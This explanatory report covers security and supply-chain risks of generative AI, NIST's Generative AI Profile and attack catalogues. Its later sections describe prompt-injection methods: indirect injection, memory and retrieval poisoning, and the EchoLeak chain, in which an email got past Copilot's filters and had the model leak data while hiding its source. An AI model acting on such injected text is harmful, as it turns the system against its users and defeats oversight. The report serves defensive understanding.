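# Information security and value-chain risks of generative AI deployments

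## What generative AI systems are built from and who supplies the parts

A generative AI system is a generative model, which produces text, images, code or other content, together with the software, data, tools and interfaces that make it usable. Few organisations build an entire system themselves. An insurer or a hospital may rent the model from one company, access it through software from a second and connect it to services from a third, adding only its own documents and instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) noted in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building, and that this is more common in generative AI than in older, predictive AI. A deployed system's value chain consists of all the parties and components that contribute to it, from training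 data to finished application.

A developer is an organisation that trains or substantially modifies a model. A deployer puts a generative AI system to use in its own work or products. A third party is any other supplier of data, models, software, hosting or tools that a developer or deployer relies on. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, an insurer that downloads a model and retrains it heavily on old claims files is both a developer and a deployer.

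### The three aims of information security

NIST's glossary, following US law, defines *information security* as protecting information, and the systems that handle it, against anyone who would read, use, reveal, disrupt, change or destroy them without permission. The protection has three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information. A support chatbot that shows one customer another customer's medical report breaches confidentiality. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and it includes authenticity, the assurance that something comes from where it appears to. An attacker who alters a coding assistant's training data so that the assistant proposes insecure code has broken its integrity, even if no confidential information leaks. Availability means timely and reliable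 access. When a hosted model goes down, every product that depends on it loses availability at once.

The Generative AI Profile (2024) of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* sorts the risks of generative AI into twelve categories. Its information security category covers the availability of the system and the integrity and, "when applicable", the confidentiality of code, training data and model weights. The qualification matters because some developers publish their weights. They don't need to keep those weights confidential, but their users still need to know that the copy they downloaded is genuine.

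### The parts of a system

A foundation model is one that a developer has trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many uses. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet. The developer then trains it further on example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. Training produces the model's weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored as a file, so anyone who can copy or alter that file can copy or alter the model.

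Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a narrower set of data. Retrieval-augmented generation leaves the weights unchanged and instead looks up relevant documents when a question arrives and adds them to the model's input. To make the documents searchable, software splits them into passages, and a second, smaller model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A database then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The second model is another component, often from a different supplier, and the stored numbers are usable only with the version that produced them.

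Many model developers keep their weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one program can send to another. The customer sends text and gets text back. Other model developers release their weights for anyone to run. A customer of several model companies may use a model gateway, which is software that routes requests to the different providers and usually holds the customer's keys, the secret strings that identify the paying account. Developers use gateways to manage those keys, switch between models, cut costs, fall back on a second provider when the first fails, and work with a single address, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

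A tool is a function or outside service that the system can call, such as search, email or payment, and a connector is the software that links the system to such a service. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, to achieve a goal. Ordinary software sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and specifies its inputs. The software executes the call, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the process. Because the model only produces text, the harm that a bad tool call can do depends on what the surrounding software will execute.

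### From training data to the user

Each party along the chain has a different view of the system and a different hold on it.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources (websites, dataset publishers, labellers) | Their own material, but seldom who trains on it | The content, sometimes after a dataset has already listed it | That users respect the licence |
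| Developer | Training data in bulk, training code, weights, test results | The data mix, the weights, the model's trained behaviour | Data too large to read, and other models that wrote or filtered it |
| Model host (often the developer) | Each prompt and response it processes | The model version, its settings and filters | Its own hardware and software suppliers |
| Model repository | Uploaded files and their descriptions | Which files it offers under which name | That the uploader made the model as described |
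| Maintainers of software libraries | Usually none of the deployer's data | Code that runs inside the deployer's or host's systems | The libraries that their own code uses |
| Gateway operator | Prompts, responses and tool data, usually also the keys | Which model answers, the text in both directions, the reported usage | That the provider ran the model it named |
| Connector supplier | The contents of each tool call, and often credentials for the outside service | The action taken and the result reported back | That the deployer really intended the call |
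| Deployer | Its own instructions, documents and logs, and the final output | Instructions, documents, permissions, choice of suppliers | Most of what happens before and behind the API |
| User | Their own messages and the reply | What they write or attach | The deployer's care with their data, and often the answer itself |

A foundation model's developer has the weights and the data, but the data comes from more sources than anyone can inspect, and a supplier can change its cleaning methods without telling the people downstream. The proportion of data from each source also affects the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives the example of a mixture with 80% of the data from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Anyone who can edit those percentages can change the model without altering any of the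 documents.

Developers also build on one another's models in ways other than fine-tuning. A model may generate training examples for another, rewrite or filter its data, or grade its answers. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced these relationships for four well-documented model releases. Their software searched technical reports, model descriptions and code, recorded each dependency with the passage that supported it, and repeated the search for each model or dataset it found. It recovered 1,060 dependencies, in chains up to eight steps long. In several cases the original developers had not known of the dependency. In one chain, the model SmolLM3 depended on a mathematics dataset, the dataset on a classifier that had selected its data, and the classifier on material under the licence of Meta's Llama models. These figures are a lower bound because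 the method finds only documented dependencies. A closed model with little documentation would appear to have almost none.

Released weights mostly reach users through repositories. The largest, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Even a small application can depend on several layers of models and datasets. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) traces one open-source project to two models on Hugging Face, and those models to two datasets used to train them. A conventional inventory of software libraries would leave out the models and datasets.

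Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that organisations use in production, from data collection to serving. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including the dependencies of those dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages, and the whole stack has roughly 392 million lines of code. No single deployer needs to install all of it. A deployer that rents a hosted model leaves much of the code to the host, but still relies on that code without having a list of its components.

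Web traffic is normally encrypted, but *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a gateway ends the sender's encrypted session and opens a new one to the model provider. The prompt, the response and all the tool data therefore exist on the gateway in plain text. An organisation that runs its own gateway keeps that text in-house, while using an outside service lets the operator read and rewrite all of it.

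Tests can partly measure how operators use that power. For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent matched requests to 20 outside relays and to the official APIs of the two models the relays were selling, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Answers differed detectably from the official ones at seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price, and at two of the ten that did not. Four relays returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, and at one of these the account balance confirmed that the customer paid for the extra tokens. The researchers screened 3,332 responses for injected content and confirmed none. The relays were not a random sample, and the tests could not establish which model had answered or why the token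 counts differed. Customers cannot establish this either, and they usually have no official answers to compare against.

### A claims agent

An insurer might build an agent to settle small household claims. The agent reads customers' emails, retrieves the relevant policy documents, calls a hosted model through a gateway run by an outside company, and issues payments through a third-party connector. The insurer is the deployer, which wrote the instructions, owns the policy documents and decides what the agent may do. A customer might write that a burst pipe has ruined the kitchen floor and attach a repair invoice for £1,800.

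1. The email arrives. The customer wrote the message and a builder wrote the invoice, so people outside the insurer now control part of what the model will receive.
2. The agent's software searches the policy documents and finds the passages on water damage. This happens on the insurer's own machines, though with a database and a retrieval model that others made.
3. The software joins the insurer's instructions, the email, the invoice, the policy passages and the list of tools into one prompt, and sends it off. Control passes to the gateway operator.
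4. The gateway decrypts the prompt, chooses a provider and forwards it. Further components may sit on this route, and *AEX* (2026) lists some of them: logging software, other intermediaries, and middleware that inserts default settings or policy text. Control passes to the model host.
5. The model produces a tool call to pay £1,800 less the customer's excess. The host sends it back, and control returns to the gateway operator, who could alter the amount or the payee before passing it on.
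6. The insurer's software receives the call. For a moment the insurer has control again, and this is its last chance to check the payment before money moves.
7. The software submits the payment. Control passes to the connector supplier, and from there to the bank.
8. The connector reports success. That report goes into the next prompt, which travels through the gateway to the host once more so that the model can draft a reply to the customer.

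The insurer's logs can record what it sent to the gateway and what came back, but not what happened in between. If the customer receives £18,000, the mistake might have started in the invoice, the retrieved passage, the gateway, the model or the connector. NIST's Profile says that having so many third-party components and data sources may make it difficult to attribute a fault to any one of them.

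### How this differs from ordinary software supply

Ordinary software also consists largely of other people's work, and companies have long managed this by reading the code, comparing versions, checking digital fingerprints and deciding when to install updates. These methods work for the claims agent's database and payment connector, but they work poorly for the model.

A model is hard to inspect partly because its behaviour is learned. Cesarano and Monperrus separate symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained ones, such as weights. A competent programmer can work out what a script does by reading it, but nobody can do this with the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. A matching fingerprint shows that the weights are the ones the publisher released. It doesn't show that the publisher trained them as described, because repeating the training would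 not reproduce the same file bit for bit. A model that was already faulty when published will also pass the fingerprint check.

Language models also receive instructions and data through the same channel. A properly written database query keeps a command separate from the data it uses, such as a customer's name, so the database never treats the name as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The model processes the claims agent's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text, so it may follow a sentence in the email that is phrased as an order. Prompt injection attacks exploit this.

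The provider of a hosted model can change the model behind the API without any action by the deployer, whereas an installed library stays at the same version until the company installs another. In an early case from 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on a well-known test of recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Cesarano and Monperrus, who describe the case, add that users had no earlier version to go back to and no public list of changes. Such changes rarely cause a crash. The claims agent would keep answering emails, but it might read invoices slightly less accurately or write amounts in a format that the payment software parses incorrectly.

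An outside gateway adds a second place where this can happen. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 pairings of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had either started or stopped differing detectably from the official service. The researchers compared the second round with newly collected official answers, so a change in the official model alone would not explain the result, although some pairings near the detection threshold may have crossed it by chance.

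## How NIST's Generative AI Profile classifies security and value-chain risks

An organisation that relies on this many outside parties needs a list of what can go wrong and a way to divide the work of preventing it. NIST offers both in two voluntary documents. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0), released in January 2023, covers all kinds of AI, and the Generative AI Profile, released in July 2024, applies the framework to generative models.

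### The framework and the profile

The framework splits risk management into four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and lines of responsibility that the other functions depend on. Map means establishing what a system is for, what it consists of and who it could affect. Measure means testing the system and tracking the risks identified during mapping. Manage means deciding how to respond to those risks, starting with the most serious, and carrying out the response.

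For the insurer's claims agent, governing includes naming the person responsible for its payments, and mapping includes listing the gateway, the model host and the payment connector. The insurer might measure whether a doctored invoice can change the amount paid, and manage that risk by capping payments or switching the agent off. If the insurer takes on a new supplier or a test fails, it returns to the earlier steps.

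Each function divides into categories and then subcategories. Each subcategory describes a feature of a well-run organisation in one sentence. Govern 6.2, for example, describes having contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems. A profile explains what the framework's subcategories involve in a particular setting, application or technology. This profile is "cross-sectoral", meaning it covers a technology that hospitals, banks and retailers all use.

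The profile began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to produce a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST consulted an open public working group, published a draft in April 2024 and issued the final version that July. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile, which was nonbinding guidance, stayed in circulation.

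### The twelve risks

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The profile's twelve categories cover risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse. In a footnote, NIST suggests that they could be grouped into technical risks (from model malfunctions), misuse by humans, and ecosystem risks (to society more widely).

| Risk | Main concern | Group in the footnote |
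|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier routes to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content in a confident tone | Technical |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, encouragement of self-harm or crime | Technical |
| Data privacy | Leaks, misuse or inference of personal data | All three |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions | Ecosystem |
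| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, uneven performance, overly uniform output | Technical |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, unwarranted distrust, emotional entanglement | Misuse |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content at scale | Misuse |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets | Ecosystem |
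| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual imagery of children, or of adults without their consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party components that nobody has traced or vetted | Technical |

The "information integrity" category is easy to confuse with integrity in the security sense, which falls under "information security." Information integrity concerns whether people can trust what they read and see, so it includes risks such as convincing fake photographs.

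### Information security

The first half of Section 2.9 of the profile covers AI as a tool for attackers. NIST noted in 2024 that language models could already discover some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, and that they might strengthen hacking, malware and phishing. It also foresaw AI assistants that would advise sophisticated attackers on how to evade detection and gain further privileges inside a system. Such attacks can target organizations that don't use AI themselves, so the insurer would receive better-written phishing emails even if it had never built a claims agent.

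The other half covers attacks on AI systems themselves. A generative AI system enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can try to get in or interfere. NIST's main examples are data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with training data, and prompt injection. An attacker can inject a prompt directly, by typing malicious input into the system, or indirectly, by planting it in content the system is likely to retrieve. The indirect method requires no access to the system itself. By the time NIST wrote the profile, researchers had already used it to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely. Even ordinary queries to a closed commercial model can reveal undisclosed information about it.

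An organisation can avoid this second kind of exposure by not deploying the system, or reduce it by giving the system less to do, but it cannot control whether attackers use AI. Different people also handle the two kinds of exposure. A general security team deals with phishing and patching, while the builders of the claims agent have to decide what happens when an invoice contains an instruction. NIST uses a single label for both kinds. The label appears on an action about testing highly capable models for offensive cyber abilities (GV-1.3-003), which is mainly a developer's job, and on one about which fields an incident report should contain (GV-4.3-002), which any deployer could do.

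### Value chain and component integration

Section 2.12 covers risks that can arise without an attacker. They come from third-party components, such as datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries, that someone obtained improperly or failed to vet. Organisations further down the chain then cannot tell what they have or who is accountable for it. Ordinary software has this problem too, but NIST gives three reasons why generative AI makes it worse. The first is that training data may be too large for people to vet.

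Foundation models are also difficult to train, so many products reuse a small number of them. A flaw in one popular model can then appear in thousands of otherwise unrelated applications. NIST discusses the consequences mostly outside the value-chain section, under harmful bias and homogenisation, where it describes foundation models as possible "bottlenecks" or single points of failure.

The last reason is how widely other devices and services may incorporate generative AI. The insurer might acquire a language model without deciding to if its document-management supplier adds a summarising feature in a routine update. One suggested action (GV-1.6-002) is therefore for organisations to define when they may exempt generative AI embedded in other software from their inventories.

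A faulty component can cause harm even if it never becomes part of the system. NIST points to test datasets with mislabelled examples. Developers and deployers use these datasets to compare models, so errors in a third party's test data could lead the insurer to choose the weaker model.

### How to read a suggested action

The longest part of the profile consists of tables of suggested actions, each with an identifier and a set of risk tags. In GV-6.1-009, GV stands for Govern, 6.1 is the framework's subcategory on risks from third parties, and 009 marks the ninth action under it. The final digits do not indicate priority. The other functions have the prefixes MP, MS and MG, for Map, Measure and Manage.

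Under GV-6.1-009, a procurement action, organisations update their pre-purchase checks to cover security, privacy and intellectual property, and to identify products with embedded generative AI. NIST also suggests monitoring suppliers after purchase and checking them against incident and vulnerability databases. The action has six tags: data privacy, human-AI configuration, information security, intellectual property, value chain and harmful bias.

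MS-2.7-001 belongs to the subcategory on evaluating security and resilience. Under it, organisations use established security measures to assess the likelihood and size of many threats, including backdoors, compromised dependencies, eavesdropping, data breaches and the theft of model weights. It is tagged with data privacy, information integrity, information security and value chain.

In MG-3.1-002, which covers the monitoring of third-party resources, NIST suggests testing for risks in the value chain. Its examples include data poisoning, malware, hardware vulnerabilities, labour practices, compliance with rules on where data may be stored, and "geopolitical alignment". A security engineer can scan a model file for malware, but someone else has to find out how a supplier treats the people who label its data, and it is hard to say what test would establish geopolitical alignment.

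Below each subcategory's table of actions, NIST lists the kinds of work the actions may be relevant to. For Govern 6.1, these are operation and monitoring, procurement, and third-party entities. The list covers the subcategory as a whole, and NIST warns that an action meant for developers may not concern deployers, so each organisation has to decide which actions apply to it.

The final text of the profile contains 212 actions across 49 subcategories. Counts in published summaries differ, perhaps partly because some summaries follow the April 2024 draft. One action's identifier is misprinted as "GV4.3--001", so a simple automated search would miss it.

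| Function | All actions | Tagged information security | Tagged value chain | Tagged both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 16 | 22 | 6 |
| Map | 39 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Measure | 72 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| Manage | 43 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 212 | 51 | 36 | 9 |

Seventy-eight actions carry the information security tag, the value-chain tag, or both. Most of the value-chain actions are in Govern, where they concern policies, inventories and contracts, and only three are in Measure. One of those three concerns the wellbeing of people who have to view disturbing material during training and maintenance. An organisation that completed the value-chain actions would therefore have extensive documentation about its suppliers but few measurements of what they supplied.

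The tags are useful for a first search but unreliable as a filter. An inventory of every third party with access to the organisation's content (GV-6.1-007) is basic to confidentiality, yet it has only the value-chain tag. Keeping spare copies of data and model weights (GV-6.2-005) protects availability, but its only tag is harmful bias and homogenisation. Testing fallback arrangements (GV-6.2-006) has only the information-integrity tag. The insurer would miss the last two actions if it searched under both security and value chain. One action has a tag, "Civil Rights violations", that is not among the twelve risks.

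### What the classification obscures

The footnote that groups the twelve risks puts information security under misuse and value chain under technical risks. Neither risk fits its category well. A thief who copies a developer's weights is misusing a computer system, but the theft may involve the model only as files on a disk. Indirect prompt injection requires both a malicious person and a technical weakness, the model's inability to separate instructions from data. A value-chain failure can be an honest labelling error, a supplier's negligence or deliberate sabotage, and if the component is a widely used model, the effects may spread across the whole ecosystem.

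NIST calls the grouping only one possible scheme and says some risks cut across it. But it places data privacy in all three groups, and it could have done the same with information security. Assigning work by group could leave some risks unaddressed. For example, if a "misuse" team handles information security and a "technical" team handles suppliers, both teams could overlook a poisoned model from a third party.

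The public working group considered only governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents, so the actions mostly address those four themes. Content provenance means recording where text, images or data came from and how they have changed, for example through watermarks. The results can look odd to a security specialist. Under Measure 2.7, the subcategory on security and resilience, four of the nine actions are wholly or partly about provenance, and one of them is a survey of users' satisfaction with AI-generated content. The information-integrity tag appears on 73 actions, and the information-security tag on 51. None of the 212 actions recommends limiting the permissions of the generative system itself, although that is among the first things a security engineer would do with an agent that can make payments.

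NIST also restricted the profile to risks supported by evidence and left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. That was a sensible rule for a document that had to cover risks ranging from deepfakes to energy use, but it limited the contents to what people knew in mid-2024. NIST promised that later revisions would add risks, subcategories and actions as evidence accumulated.

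NIST's Generative AI Profile contains little about AI agents. The phrase "autonomous agents" occurs once, in the threat list of MS-2.7-001, between reverse engineering and model theft. NIST doesn't define it there, and its position suggests agents that attack a system more than agents that an organisation wants to protect. Elsewhere in the profile, "agents" refers to chemical and biological ones. The appendices don't mention AI agents, but they note that inputs and content delivered through plugins, the add-ons that connect a language model to outside services, often come from many places, with "inconsistent or insufficient access control". That describes much of the claims agent's problem, but the passage is about incident disclosure, and the only action that mentions plugins (GV-4.2-003) is about documenting their impact.

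The actions are voluntary, and most are organisational. Thirty-one begin with "Establish", usually followed by policies, procedures or processes. Few are specific enough for an outsider to tell whether an organisation has failed to carry them out. For example, if one insurer spent a month trying to break its agent and another wrote two pages about threats, both could report that they had carried out MS-2.7-001.

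There is still a good case for this breadth. A hospital, a bank and a model developer face different threats, and guidance detailed enough for one would be wrong for the others. Attack techniques also change faster than a government agency can revise its guidance, but organisations will still need an inventory, a named owner and a rehearsed incident plan when today's techniques are obsolete. Many security failures happen because nobody knew that a supplier had access, or nobody had the authority to switch the system off. The numbering gives lawyers, auditors and engineers a shared reference, and an organisation that already manages software suppliers can add generative AI to its existing procedures.

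That defence works better for Govern than for Measure. It is reasonable to let an organisation decide who approves a supplier. But a tester checking whether the organisation's agent resists an injected instruction needs a list of attacks, and "apply established security measures" offers little guidance because those measures were developed for software that keeps commands and data separate.

### Catalogues that start from the attack

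NIST classifies attacks on machine-learning systems in a document separate from its Generative AI Profile. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues at NIST and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, drafted a first version, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019). Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. NIST published a fuller taxonomy in January 2024 and a revised edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025.

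According to NIST, the 2025 edition sorts attacks on generative AI into four broad classes. Evasion means crafting an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. Poisoning corrupts what the model learns from, and a privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. Misuse means getting round a model's restrictions to do something harmful with it. Only the first three apply to predictive AI, such as a system that flags suspicious transactions. Vassilev, the lead author, also lists agents and supply-chain attacks among the updates, along with an index for citing particular attacks and defences precisely. The index is partly meant to help companies build products that check compliance.

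A draft of the next edition, Special Publication 2400-102, came out on 9 November 2026 and is open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Alie Fordyce, Xander Davies and Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's announcement (2026) describes the draft as focused on "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for super intelligence, the term that recent NIST documents use where earlier ones said AI. The draft has a new index of attacks on agents. Agents took up two words in the profile's threat list a little over two years earlier and are now the main subject of a NIST security publication, though the draft is not yet settled guidance.

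MITRE's own catalogue, ATLAS, organizes attacks by stage, using a format adapted from ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of conventional intrusions. Each column covers a tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that stage, such as gaining initial access or stealing data, and lists techniques for achieving it. ATLAS also includes case studies, from both real incidents and researchers' exercises, that trace an attack from one technique to the next. This suits people who monitor systems because it shows what an intruder is likely to have done already and may do next.

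The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its list of common web vulnerabilities, also publishes a top ten list of risks for applications that use language models. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, supply chain, data and model poisoning, and "excessive agency", which arises when an application has more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. Each entry includes examples and preventive steps because OWASP writes for application developers. The profile's passage on plugins links to this list.

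The approaches differ in how they treat the same attack on the claims agent. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a repair invoice, and the agent sends the payment to the wrong account. The insurer would find this attack under information security in the Generative AI Profile, which suggests having testers try prompt injection (MS-2.7-007) and makes further suggestions about incident plans and contracts. NIST's taxonomy would classify it as indirect prompt injection by an attacker who controls a document but has no access to the model. ATLAS would place the hidden instruction in a sequence of steps that ends with the loss of money. OWASP's list would separate the attack into two faults, prompt injection and excessive agency. A developer could remove the excessive agency by requiring a person to approve any new payee, even if prompt injection could not be fully prevented.

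The attack catalogues help little when a supplier goes bankrupt, retires a model or changes its terms, because these events aren't attacks. They also don't specify who at the insurer should pay for the testing or who should tell the customer. The profile is a better guide to those questions. A deployer can use the profile's actions to assign the work and an attack catalogue to decide what the work should include. Frameworks written specifically for agents build on both, and some add controls that the profile lacks.

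### The draft successor to the framework

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment. NIST calls it the successor to the profile's parent framework, AI RMF 1.0. The illustration with the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Version 1.0 remains the finished text until NIST completes the new one.

It is unclear whether the Generative AI Profile will get a second edition as well. Every action number in the profile contains the number of a subcategory in version 1.0 of the framework. If version 2.0 renumbers those subcategories, a contract that cites only "GV-6.1-009" could point to the wrong part of the framework or to nothing, so anyone who cites an action should also name the July 2024 profile.

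## Attacks through what a model reads

A fraudster may be able to misdirect the insurer's claims agent by submitting a repair invoice that contains instructions, since the agent has to read invoices to process claims. This requires no password or access to the insurer's computers. The attack is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model's input doesn't separate instructions from data.

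### Why injected instructions work

Before each step, the claims agent's software builds a prompt from the request, everything the agent has received or retrieved, and the insurer's system instructions, the standing text that describes the agent's job and limits. It labels each part with a marker, then turns the whole prompt, including the markers, into one sequence of tokens.

This sequence does contain markers for the developer's standing instructions, so *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) slightly overstates the case when it calls the sequence "undifferentiated" and says nothing in it marks them. But the markers are also tokens, and their influence depends on what the model learned in training. During training, the developer rewards the model for putting system instructions ahead of the user's wishes and for treating retrieved text as material to work on. This produces a strong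 tendency to do so, but nothing enforces it. An operating system, by contrast, checks a program's permissions each time the program tries to open a protected file, and no wording inside the file can change the outcome.

An injected instruction succeeds when it resembles text that the model has learned to follow. A line in the invoice might imitate a notice from the insurer, or present a change of bank account as a routine step in settling the claim. If the model follows that line, its tool call has the same form as a legitimate one. The payment software receives an amount and a payee, with no record of which part of the prompt they came from.

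### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Direct and indirect injection usually have different victims. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's or deployer's instructions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For example, a customer might try to make an insurer's chatbot reveal its confidential instructions. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim and may never see the text that redirected the agent.

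In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. They describe jailbreaking as a user's attempt to defeat the intent of the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful content that the model would otherwise refuse to produce, and prompt injection as a third party's attempt to turn the system against its user. An injected instruction can therefore ask for something ordinary, such as paying a builder £1,800. The payment is wrong only because the instruction came from someone with no right to give it, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection.

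The boundaries are unclear in practice. Direct injection and jailbreaking often use the same tricks, and Nasr and colleagues' definition leaves little room for direct injection. A customer who writes to the claims agent could count as its user or as a third party. It is safer for the insurer to treat the customer as a third party, because the agent then gives no authority to anything in the customer's email.

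### The first systematic account

When the programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, the attacker was typically someone typing into a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection, in which the attacker is someone other than the user, and provided its first taxonomy.

An attacker can leave text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to an assistant that reads incoming messages, or persuade a user to copy and paste it. The text can be invisible to people. In tests on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, hidden instructions on a web page still affected the assistant in the browser's sidebar. A short instruction may be enough to make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

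Greshake and colleagues sorted attacks by the harm they cause, because they expected techniques to change faster than attackers' aims. Their categories are information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. They compared giving a model untrusted text to running untrusted code. They also noticed that an injected prompt might only need to state a goal and leave the model to work out how to reach it, whereas a program has to spell out every step. The comparison to code understates this advantage for the attacker.

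They demonstrated the attacks on real products and on applications they had built themselves. The demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work against a system with serious defences.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working attack that could extract confidential data from Copilot with a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack stage by stage.

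The email came from outside the organisation, contained no malware, and read like a business request to a human recipient. Its wording got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected prompts.

The attacker's email took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot then searched for relevant material and put the email in the same prompt as internal documents. Because Copilot could read whatever the employee could, those documents included information the attacker had no right to see.

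The model followed the email's instructions, picking out sensitive details and writing them into a web address in its answer. The email also told the model not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer showed the employee where the address had come from.

Copilot could not send emails itself, but the program that displayed the answer automatically tried to load an image from the address, and that request carried the data out. Two more safeguards should have stopped this. One removed outside links from answers but missed the form of link that the attack used. The other allowed images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request.

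Aim Security reported the problem privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against them. The "real-world" exploit in Reddy and Gujral's title was therefore a working attack on a real product, with no known theft. They also call it "zero-click", which is accurate only in the sense that the employee clicked no link, since the attack still required the employee to use Copilot.

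Most of the failures in this chain were outside the model, in the retrieval step, the link filter and the list of approved domains. A better link filter would have stopped the attack without changing the model's behaviour. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot's context in some settings, which makes the assistant safer but can deprive it of relevant information.

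### Tools, memory and retrieval stores

If a model can only answer questions, an injected instruction can only distort the answer. For example, the claims agent might tell an employee that an invalid claim is valid. The same instruction can make a system leak private data if it can access that data and send it out, or move money if it has a payment tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed. It adds that an attacker does not need to choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises those inboxes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of 206 works, includes messages from other agents among the untrusted inputs, so an injection that takes over one agent may spread through what that agent writes to the next.

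Many agents also keep notes between sessions, such as a customer's preferences or the state of an unfinished task. An injected instruction can make the agent save a note containing further instructions, which it then reads in later sessions, when the original document is no longer in the prompt. Greshake and colleagues foresaw this in 2023, including when several applications share one memory. In early 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on Google's Gemini, using a document with hidden instructions that altered the assistant's long-term memory after a later action by the user. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed the user's participation and Gemini displayed a notice when its memory changed. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports four research attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory.

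Attackers can similarly exploit a retrieval store, the collection of documents that a system searches for relevant passages. An attacker who can add one document, perhaps through a shared drive or a public wiki, can word it to resemble the questions people are likely to ask, so that the system retrieves it for anyone who asks something similar. The document doesn't need to contain an instruction, because a false sentence about which repairs a policy covers could also change what the claims agent pays.

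Unlike poisoning training data, poisoning a retrieval store does not change the model's weights, so deleting the poisoned document removes it from future prompts. But before anyone finds the document, the agent may have copied its contents into a customer's file or its own memory, where they look like the agent's own work.

### How often attacks succeed

Public competitions provide the largest samples of attacks by people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants tried to get agents built on 22 models to break specific rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total. The published success rates are higher because they divide successes by user sessions rather than by attempts. Indirect injection led to prohibited actions in 36.8% of sessions, compared with 4.2% for direct injection.

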